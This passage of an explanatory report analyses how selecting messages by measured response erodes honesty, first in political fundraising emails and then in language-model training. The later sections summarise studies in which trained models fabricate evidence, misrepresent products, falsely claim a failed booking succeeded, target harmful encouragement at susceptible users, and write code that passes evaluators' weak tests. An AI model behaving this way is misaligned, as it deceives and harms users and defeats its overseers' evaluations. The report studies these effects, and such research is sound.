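Mummalaneni and colleagues used donation records to study the emails themselves. They took 764 emails that 19 Democratic presidential candidates sent between May 25 and June 26, 2019, and compared them with each candidate's daily donations in each state. Software counted words in 42 psychological categories, such as negative emotion. The researchers then condensed these into 14 traits, with labels such as "empathy", "vulnerability" and "solicitation" (asking for money). In simplified form, their model is:

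log(donations) = candidate's usual level in that state + effect of that day + effect of number of emails + effects of the 14 traits + unexplained part

The first two terms adjust for candidates who are always popular in a state and for days when everybody raises more. The model then estimates each trait's effect separately for each candidate, based on whether the candidate raised more than usual when the past three days' emails contained more of that trait than usual.

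No email trait helped or hurt all four leading candidates. Joe Biden raised more when his emails used more empathetic language or asked more directly for money, while Bernie Sanders raised less with either. Language of vulnerability was associated with higher donations for Elizabeth Warren and lower ones for Biden. The researchers estimate that small changes in wording could raise a candidate's donations by about 9% on average, though no campaign tested this prediction.

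The individual effects are probably less certain than they look. The study has thousands of observations because it counts each state separately, but people in every state got the same emails, so the 14 effects for each candidate rest on only about a month of changes in wording. News, such as a good debate performance, may also change how the next email sounds and raise donations without the email causing the rise. When the researchers allowed for each candidate's good and bad weeks, the estimates stayed similar, but more of them became statistically insignificant.

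The study also can't show whether dishonest emails raise more money. It didn't cover subject lines, where many of the tricks appear, and a word count can't show whether a donation match is real.

The study's most useful result about testing is that candidates often raised more when they departed from their usual style, which suggests they didn't know what worked for them. Either their tests hadn't yet found the best wording or they had tested other things, such as subject lines and suggested amounts. The differences between candidates also support the worry that lines borrowed from Obama's campaign didn't suit everyone who used them.

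### What the average hides

Mummalaneni and colleagues measured total donations, so they couldn't tell whether an increase came from many people giving once or a few giving repeatedly. A campaign that judges emails by dollars per recipient has the same problem. Suppose it runs one of two fundraising programs for a season, each with a list of a million people:

calm program: 4,000 donors × $25 = $100,000, or 10 cents per recipient

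alarming program: 2,000 donors × $25 + 100 donors × 40 gifts × $25 = $150,000, or 15 cents per recipient

The alarming program wins because it raises 50% more. But it has about half as many donors, and two-thirds of its money comes from 100 people who gave $1,000 each. Some of these people may be rich and glad to help, while others may have dementia or think each message is a personal plea from a politician they admire. The program's average of 15 cents per recipient would be the same in either case. More than 99% of recipients give nothing to either program, so the typical recipient behaves the same way under both.

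These numbers are invented, but the records that Bonica and the Times used contain the same kind of imbalance. An A/B test that measures only dollars per recipient would not reveal it, but a campaign could see it in its own data, because it knows how often each person has given and which gifts it has refunded. For example, it could count the people who have given more than 100 times and call a few to ask whether they meant to.

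## A worked model of selection by response

Suppose a campaign could give every draft email a score for honesty. If the less honest drafts tend to raise more money, sending the top earner will usually lower honesty, even if nobody at the campaign wants that. A short formula shows by how much:

expected change in honesty = correlation × spread × expected maximum

The correlation is between honesty and measured response across the drafts, and runs from −1 to 1. The spread is the standard deviation of honesty, roughly how far a typical draft is from the average. The expected maximum is how far the best of k drafts beats the average response, on average, in standard deviations of response, if responses follow a bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two drafts, 1.03 for four, 1.63 for 12 and 1.82 for 18.

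Take 18 drafts, the most that Obama's team is reported to have tried, and a correlation of −0.2. Assume for now that the test groups are large enough to measure response accurately. The winner's response is on average 1.82 standard deviations above the mean, and each of those goes with a loss of 0.2 standard deviations of honesty:

−0.2 × 1 × 1.82 ≈ −0.36 standard deviations

This is an average, and about 36% of winners would still be more honest than a typical draft. The formula doesn't include how much more money the winner raises than the other drafts, so the average loss of honesty is the same whether that gap is small or large.

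Nobody seems to have published this correlation for campaign emails, so −0.2 is only an illustration. The same wording should do equally well in a test whether its claim is true or false, but a negative correlation is still plausible because a writer who is willing to lie has more claims to choose from. For example, an honest writer can offer a fivefold match only if a donor has agreed to pay for it.

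The closest evidence is about pressure rather than honesty. *Rossi's Roundup*, a newsletter from the fundraising firm RKD Group, cites an analysis of 3.8 billion nonprofit emails in which those with urgent language got 48% more clicks. The analysis wasn't an experiment, so the difference may arise because charities use urgent language when people are already inclined to give.

### When the next drafts start from the winner

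One round matters little if the writers start afresh the next day. But if they use each winner as a template, and the new drafts vary around it as much as the old ones varied, honesty falls by another 0.36 standard deviations every round. After ten rounds it is 3.6 standard deviations below where it began, and only about one in 7,000 of the original drafts would have scored that low.

Writers probably don't copy winners that closely. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* includes a formula that cattle breeders use to predict how selecting animals for one trait will change another. It also accounts for how strongly calves resemble their parents. For emails, the equivalent is the share of a winner's difference from the writers' usual style that carries over into the next drafts. If half carries over, the drafts settle 0.36 standard deviations below the usual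 level of honesty. If 80% does, they settle 1.46 below. A team that keeps returning to its own standards can therefore test every day without drifting very far.

Some senders keep one standard email and test a single new version against it. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) analyzes a similar process, in which a computer keeps its best candidate until a random variation beats it. When the variations are as good on average as the current best, the score rises by 0.40 standard deviations per test. If the correlation between honesty and the score is −0.2, honesty would fall by 0.08 standard deviations per test. When the variations are one standard deviation worse on average, the score rises by only 0.08 per test. The model assumes that improvements never become harder to find, which can't be true of emails for long.

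### Costs that arrive late or fall on others

The test ends after a few hours, so it misses anything that honesty earns later. According to M+R's *Email Messaging* (2025), a benchmark report, nonprofits raised $58 for every 1,000 fundraising emails they sent in 2024, or 5.8 cents each. Suppose a campaign's drafts earn about that much on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cent. Suppose also that each extra standard deviation of honesty brings in half a cent per recipient over the following year, because more people stay on the list and believe the next email:

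full value = money during the test + 0.5 cents × honesty

Honesty still correlates at −0.2 with the money that arrives during the test, but at about +0.29 with full value. Choosing among the same 18 drafts by full value would therefore raise honesty by 0.53 standard deviations instead of lowering it by 0.36. Selection by full value raises honesty once a standard deviation of honesty is worth more than 0.2 cents in later gifts.

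Some of the harm appears later, as the extra unsubscribes after the Danish charity's reminder showed, but campaigns have reasons to ignore it. Hughes, a digital strategist, writes in *The Dark Art of the Democratic Grift* that campaigns judge consultants by their totals at the end of the quarter. Hughes also reports that one campaign said, "We have haters because this message raised $90,000."

A campaign that waited a year before choosing its winning emails would still not count the losses of other senders. Suppose readers who feel deceived give less to everyone, and the campaign normally gets a tenth of what they give. It then loses 0.05 cents for each standard deviation of honesty it gives up, less than the 0.2 cents needed to change its choice. Selecting emails by their full value to the campaign would still lower honesty by about 0.28 standard deviations per round. Selection would stop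 favoring less honest emails only if the campaign bore at least 40% of the total loss.

Politico reported, in a passage quoted by Election Law Blog, that individual appeals were raising less than they had a few years earlier, as candidates and outside groups targeted the same donors. It also reported that congressional campaigns spent a larger share of their money on fundraising in 2022 than in the previous cycle. Both trends fit this account, but a growing number of honest emails could also have caused them.

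### Readers who adapt and readers who are easily misled

The correlation can also change as readers get used to a tactic. Suppose they respond to how alarming an email is compared with others they have received lately. The most alarming version then wins every test, but its advantage disappears once other emails become just as alarming. Staff see a gain in each test while the yearly total stays flat, and the emails keep getting more alarming.

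Alternatively, readers may stop believing a tactic once it becomes common, as may have happened with promises of ever-larger donation matches. The tactic's correlation with response then shrinks toward zero, and testing no longer pushes it further.

The correlation can even be negative when almost everyone prefers honesty. Suppose 0.5% of the people on a list are easily misled. A version that is one standard deviation less honest loses a tenth of a cent from each ordinary recipient but gains 40 cents from each of the others:

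0.995 × (−0.1) + 0.005 × 40 ≈ +0.1 cents per recipient

The less honest version wins, although 199 out of 200 recipients respond worse to it. If the campaign builds its next drafts on that version, all 200 will get emails suited to the one who is easily misled.

### How large a test has to be

All of this assumed accurate measurement, which few campaigns can afford. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level, it is:

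recipients per version = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ difference²

Here p is the average of the two rates. Telling a donation rate of 0.10% from one of 0.12% takes about 431,000 recipients per version, since p is 0.0011 and the difference is 0.0002. Real rates can be lower. TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising* reports a response rate of 0.05% for nonprofits' fundraising emails. Detecting a 20% improvement on that, to 0.06%, would take about 863,000 recipients per version.

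Email tests can't practically detect small differences in response. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, tried two sender names, "Andrew" and "Maggy", on an email that led 0.03% of recipients to give. One name's response rate was 1.3% higher than the other's. NextAfter, a fundraising research firm, lists the sample required to detect that difference as more than 143 million people.

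Tests of opens and clicks need far fewer recipients. By the same formula, telling a 20% open rate from a 24% one takes about 1,700 people per version. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) estimates that a test of newsletter engagement needs 300 to 800 users per version, depending on the size of the effect. So a small campaign that wants a clear answer has to test opens. That means testing subject lines, and a fake "Re:" in the subject line can raise the open rate.

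A campaign can still gain from a donation test that is too small to be conclusive. Feit and Berman (2018) point out in *Test & Roll* that a sender has to choose some version anyway, and choosing the worse one loses few donations when the versions are nearly equal. Their formula gives about a 34% chance of picking the worse version when the true donation rates are 0.10% and 0.12% and each version goes to 10,000 people. That is better than choosing at random, but it is weak evidence for a lasting lesson about what works.

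Luck in the results also weakens selection on honesty:

correlation with measured response = correlation with true response × √(share of variation that is real)

Suppose drafts' true donation rates average 0.11%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, and have a correlation of −0.2 with honesty.

| | Large campaign | Small campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 12 | 2 |
| Recipients per version | 200,000 | 10,000 |
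| Share of variation in results that is real | 65% | 8% |
| Change in honesty per round | −0.26 | −0.03 |

More than 90% of the variation in the small campaign's results is noise, so its own donation tests barely affect its honesty. Copying lines that won tests on larger lists is much more likely to make it less honest.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 in the context of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. In the familiar version, a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

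*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four have parallels in fundraising:

- **Regressional:** the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorer is usually less good than it looks. An email that wins partly by luck will tend to raise less on the full list than it did in the test.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal within the normal range but not outside it. Supporters may give more when a campaign describes a real threat, but that doesn't mean "All hope is lost" builds support.
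- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together for some other reason. Gifts may rise near a real reporting deadline because an election is also getting closer, and an invented deadline doesn't bring the election any nearer.
- **Adversarial:** someone deliberately raises the measure at the expense of the goal, as a consultant paid from gross receipts might.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal kind for language models. If longer answers are often better because they contain more information, the model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better.

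How bad the result gets depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are rare but not negligible. Fundraising totals may well have such a tail, since a few people who give thousands of times can make the money raised a poor measure of how many people support a candidate. But the proof concerns very heavy optimization, and choosing the best of 18 emails is mild by comparison.

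### The natural selection of bad science

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses a model of scientific research to show methods getting worse through hiring and imitation even though nobody cheats. It simulates 100 labs testing hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. A lab can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. At regular intervals an old lab closes and a new one opens, copying a successful lab's methods with small random changes.

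The numbers show why effort falls. A careful lab in the model detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones:

careful lab: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of studies are publishable

careless lab: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 26% of studies are publishable

The careless lab also runs about a fifth more studies, so it publishes roughly two and a half times as much. About 69% of its positive findings are false, compared with 36% of the careful lab's. In the simulation, new labs copy productive ones, so effort keeps falling.

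Smaldino and McElreath then let labs check each other's published findings and set the penalty for failing a check at 100 times what the original paper had earned. Even when half of all studies were such checks, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. The most successful labs were careless ones that were never caught. In a 2023 correction, they reported a coding error in the runs where labs could change how often they checked others' work, but the error didn't change their conclusions. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, a separate team rebuilt the model without Smaldino and McElreath's help.

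Consulting firms resemble these labs in some ways. They compete on output, and staff who leave take methods with them, as Mothership's founders did when they left the House Democrats' committee. A reporter who compares a promised match with FEC filings is like a lab that checks another lab's finding. Such checks are rare, and a firm that loses a client over one can still sign others.

The model's gloomy result isn't inevitable. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) shows that high effort can return, even without any checking, if labs can use theory to choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. This works because true hypotheses produce positive results more often, so labs benefit from seeking them out. A fundraising email that promises matched donations gets no more responses in its first few hours if the matching donor is real. In that respect, fundraisers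 have less reason to be careful than scientists do.

### Did people simply choose to lie?

The main objection to this account is that it makes deception sound accidental. People wrote these emails, many of them knew the claims were false, and their firms took a share of the money. Samuels, drawing on his own run for Congress, says the business involves more lying and predatory behavior than most people realize.

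Other insiders describe a mixture of deliberate design and selection by response. Blue State says manipulative tactics are often used "by design", but also that testing guides the decisions. Hughes blames "incentivized pressure" rather than malice.

An equation from evolutionary biology helps separate the two explanations. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next always has two parts:

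total change = selection + transmission

Selection is the part of the change that comes from some members of a group leaving more descendants than others, and transmission is the part that comes from descendants differing from their parents. Suppose four drafts have honesty scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4, which average 6, and the draft that scored 5 wins. Selection has lowered average honesty from 6 to 5. If the writers then deliberately exaggerate the winner's claims, so that the next drafts average 4, transmission has lowered it by another 1.

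The trend alone can't show whether selection or the changes people introduce matter more. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers learning songs over 20 generations under three sets of rules. In the first, learners preferred simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details. In the third, they preferred complex songs but forgot even more. Songs became simpler at almost the same rate each time, even though selection in the third case favored complexity. Campaign emails could likewise have become more deceptive because deceptive emails did better in tests, because writers kept adding deception, or because writers added it faster than testing removed it.

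Researchers would need records from inside campaigns to tell these apart. Four comparisons would help:

| Comparison | If tests select for deception | If writers' choices and pay drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning and losing drafts in the same test | Winners are less honest | No consistent difference |
| Drafts written before any test results | About as honest as the writers' other work | Already deceptive |
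| Senders that neither test nor copy those that do | Little change over the years | Deception grows there too |
| Firms that switch from commission to a flat fee but keep testing | Little change | Fewer deceptive emails |

The first comparison would be the most informative, and large campaigns may already have the data. Nettle cites an experiment on disgusting stories that measured both parts this way, recording which stories people chose to read and how they changed them in the retelling. It found that the choices and the changes both made the stories more disgusting. The fee comparison would be harder to interpret, because a client can also drop a flat-fee firm that raises too little.

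Until someone makes these comparisons, intent is the better explanation of where false matches come from, because someone has to write the promise and someone at the campaign could check whether the matching donor exists. Selection better explains why certain lines spread and lasted, especially since Obama's staff were so bad at predicting which emails would win. Commissions fit both explanations because they reward individual lies and help the firms that raise the most money grow. A manager who keeps sending the winning emails after donors have complained is choosing to do so, regardless of what the tests first favored.

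### Where model training is similar and where it differs

The formula also applies to a language model trained on people's reactions, as long as the reward signal doesn't depend on whether an answer is true.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this with a population of AI systems, each holding a set of beliefs. Every belief has a test score and a real value to the world, and deceptive beliefs score well but do harm. Systems with higher scores leave more copies. Deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% of the total to 35% when scores had no correlation with real value, and there were none when the correlation was perfect. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the outcome. In versions that treated fine-tuning as random mutation, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved and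 the tests changed over time. The beliefs are simulated, so the percentages don't predict anything about actual systems.

People write a campaign's email drafts, and a writer can refuse to invent a donation match. But a language model generates its own variations by chance, too many for anyone to read, so a developer has to build any such refusal into the earlier training or the reward signal.

Training also involves many more rounds. A campaign that tests one email a day completes a few hundred rounds in a year, while a training run can involve thousands of updates. Suppose each round picks the best of four answers and the correlation between honesty and reward is only −0.01:

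1,000 rounds × (−0.01) × 1.03 ≈ −10 standard deviations

This overstates what happens in practice, because each update moves the model only slightly toward the winning answers, and developers often penalize it for moving too far from where it started. But the example shows how a correlation too weak for any campaign to notice could still matter in training. Moloch's Bargain tests a version of this by training models on simulated audiences' choices.

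The last difference is who receives the result. When a campaign sends the winning email to its whole list, a misleading line that works on a few people also reaches the many who might complain about it. A chatbot can tailor its answer to what each user has written. If flattery or false claims raise the reward only with certain users, training can teach a model to use them mainly on those users. The developer's average would look much the same, and most people who tried the model would find it honest.

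## Experiments that train language models on audience response

In a real campaign, researchers can't separate the effect of optimizing emails for response from the influence of consultants, rivals and writers' habits. They can come close with a language model. They take a model that anyone can download, train it on a reward signal they choose, and compare its honesty before and after. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly with small models and simulated audiences.

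### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the experiment most like a campaign's A/B tests. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small by 2025 standards.

The models had three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, short campaign statements based on congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. The models were instructed to write persuasive or popular messages but also to stay faithful to the source.

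A model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read both pitches while playing 20 different characters drawn from a collection of profiles. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. As each character, GPT-4o-mini wrote down its thoughts and chose a product to buy. The pitch that most of the characters preferred won. This simulated audience never saw the original product description, so it couldn't tell invented details from real ones, just as donors can't tell from an email whether a matching offer is real.

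El and Zou trained the models on the results in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they threw away the losing pitches and trained the model to make the winning ones more likely. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. In both methods, the model went through the data once, which amounts to one round of choosing the better of two drafts. According to the selection formula, one such round should change honesty only slightly.

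The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles. An untrained model competing with itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins after rejection fine-tuning | Wins after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
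| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

El and Zou also used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for five kinds of misconduct. The next table shows the share of messages it flagged, averaged over three runs of the check.

| Measure | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
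| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
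| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were both for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell.

The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189% under text feedback, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, which was about five more pitches in 1,024.

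### Mismatched figures in the abstract

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs each gain with a harm, but two of the three pairings combine results from different versions of the models. For example, it reports a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama after text feedback, when sales rose by 5.9%.

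The election figures come from two different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's after text feedback, which came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's after rejection fine-tuning, which came with a 2.4% gain in vote share. The social media figures all come from Qwen after text feedback, which had a 7.5% gain, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement.

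Correcting the pairs makes the sales result look milder and leaves the election result about as strong as before. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won about 56 of every 100 contests, not that sales rose 6.3%.

### How solid the increases are

With about 1,000 messages per test, the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is too large to be chance. Most of the other changes, taken individually, could be chance. The rise in Llama's misrepresentation after text feedback is the weakest result in the abstract. The trained and untrained models both scored 2.54% in two of the three runs of the check, so the whole 14.0% rise comes from the third.

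El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models had not been influenced by either audience, so their scores should have been about the same both times. But the disinformation rate in the untrained Qwen's posts was 1.66% the first time and 2.70% the second, and the untrained Llama's rate was 7.78% and then 5.86%. The measures are noisy enough that Llama's apparent improvement after training with the first audience, from 7.78% to 5.53%, may be mostly chance.

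The trained models won more contests with the second audience too, but the harms were less consistent. Populism rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation by 18%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust, and that the other harms depend on how the audience is described.

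Some of the measures also relate only loosely to honesty. The disinformation check flagged messages containing a number that wasn't in the source. It caught a post saying that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people, when the toll in the article was at least 78. But it would miss a false claim with no number in it, and it would flag a true number that the model had learned elsewhere. The populism check searched for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which are closer to pressure tactics than to deceptive claims.

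The misrepresentation check tested whether a pitch recommended or justified unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an odd way to find false statements about a product, though it could still catch some. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

El and Zou compared 20 verdicts on each measure with human judgments. The verdicts matched the human judgments in 18 of 20 cases for four measures and in 16 for unsafe encouragement. That is reassuring for common behavior such as populism but isn't enough for rare behavior, because wrongly flagging one honest pitch in 100 would produce as many cases as the untrained Qwen model had in total.

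The misconduct that the checks found can't explain most of the gains. Suppose every additional Qwen post with an invented number was certain to win, when it would otherwise have had an even chance:

(4.79% − 1.66%) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Qwen gained 7.5 points, and at least three-quarters of that gain must have come from something other than false claims, unless the check missed many of them. The training apparently made the posts more appealing in general, with more invented numbers as a side effect.

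### Real people and simulated ones

El and Zou tested one of their results on people. They showed participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. In each pair, one pitch came from the untrained Llama model and the other from the version trained with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

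The paper estimates the odds of getting such a result by chance at about 1 in 6,000, but that estimate treats all 925 choices as independent. The choices came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger. The test also measured only appeal. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 pitches would contain a flagged claim, which is too few to show whether people reward false claims.

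Other research gives reasons to doubt that simulated audiences respond to persuasion as real people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones at 595 moments in sales conversations. After the seller pushed for a decision, 18.9% of real customers resisted but only 10.7% of simulated ones did. A model trained on such an audience would learn to push harder than real customers would tolerate. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that language models couldn't predict which comments people would rank as most convincing.

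Real audiences don't necessarily reward careful argument either. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues studied 226,775 videos about climate change in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025). Videos with emotional or moral appeals got more likes per view than others, and those with logical arguments got fewer. This suggests that training a model on likes would create pressure to leave out evidence, though it isn't evidence of deception, since an emotional video can be accurate.

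### Longer training in a simulated courtroom

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models much more intensively and found much larger effects. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A model playing the prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

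The list of evidence was fixed, so any claim that wasn't on it counted as a fabrication. This tests honesty better than looking for unsupported numbers.

The prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them for 100 steps with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after, close to the maximum possible increase of 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

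False claims were more common when the juror was harder to persuade. After training, the smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a stubborn juror. Donors who have grown suspicious might also lead campaigns to make more false claims, though they can instead ignore the email.

The models also fabricated more in situations outside their training, when they played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. The number of fabrications more than doubled in the larger model.

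Wei and colleagues also examined 8,800 trials to see which tactics went with bigger changes in the juror's belief. The strongest included misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change their mind and inventing facts, but also some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could favor whichever effective tactic the model found most easily.

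Wei and colleagues also showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether the evidence supported them. As training went on, the models classified more of these claims as true. They made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of a trial than when it came on its own. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably not deliberate, because the model no longer identified it as false, whereas a campaign manager who promises an invented donation match knows that it is invented.

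The same Qwen model served as the juror and counted the fabrications, so any systematic errors it made could affect both the reward and the measurement. But the increase from one fabrication to six is too large to attribute easily to such errors. Penalizing dishonest tactics reduced their use but also somewhat reduced persuasiveness.

### Political persuasion with real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from human audiences. In three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models set up to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a model with web search to check the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. On a sample of these, its ratings closely matched those of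 professional fact-checkers.

One of the study's methods closely resembles a campaign's choice among email drafts. Researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

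The same method helped the leading models of the time less, by about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, perhaps because many of those conversations came from better-informed models. Persuasion didn't clearly change. Copying successful messages therefore doesn't always make a model less honest.

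Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o received this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

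The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive options. Such conversations contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6, with 16.0% inaccurate:

most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation

average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation

The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade people better. A large Llama model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but wasn't more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more claims changed more minds, but false claims didn't help after controlling for the total number of claims. Models seem to persuade by making many factual claims, and they make more mistakes when they do.

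This differs from the courtroom experiment, where fabrication was associated with larger changes in belief. Wei and colleagues adjusted for the case, the model and the instructions, but not for how many claims the prosecutor made. If prosecutors who made more claims also fabricated more, that could explain part of the association. The simulated juror may also have been easier to fool than a British adult.

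Measuring opinion later might not have favored accurate claims. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month after the conversations with GPT-4o. People may keep a belief without ever learning that some of the claims behind it were wrong.

### Singling out susceptible users

An earlier experiment showed how training on user feedback can harm a few people while leaving everyone else's experience unchanged. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in almost every situation they tested.

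In one situation, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. Users rated the model before they could find out whether the booking had gone through, and they tended to rate it badly when it admitted the problem. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another experiment, users described problems such as being tempted by drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It could do this without the background saying outright that a user was gullible.

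If harmful encouragement raised approval from 40% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users, overall approval would rise by only one percentage point, which a developer could easily miss. The change didn't show up on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity either, where the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

The model's written reasoning also changed. When the researchers let it reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning" and caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Kind words in the reasoning are not evidence that training did no harm.

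Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Their experiment shows that models can learn through training to find users who reward harmful advice, if such users exist. It doesn't show how many real people would do so, because the researchers designed the susceptible users themselves. Donation records suggest that political donors include a small, unusually responsive group.

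### Convincing answers that are still wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs, then paid people to judge the results, giving them three minutes per story question and ten per program.

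Training the models raised people's approval of their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but the answers were hardly more correct. Evaluators also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, rising from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

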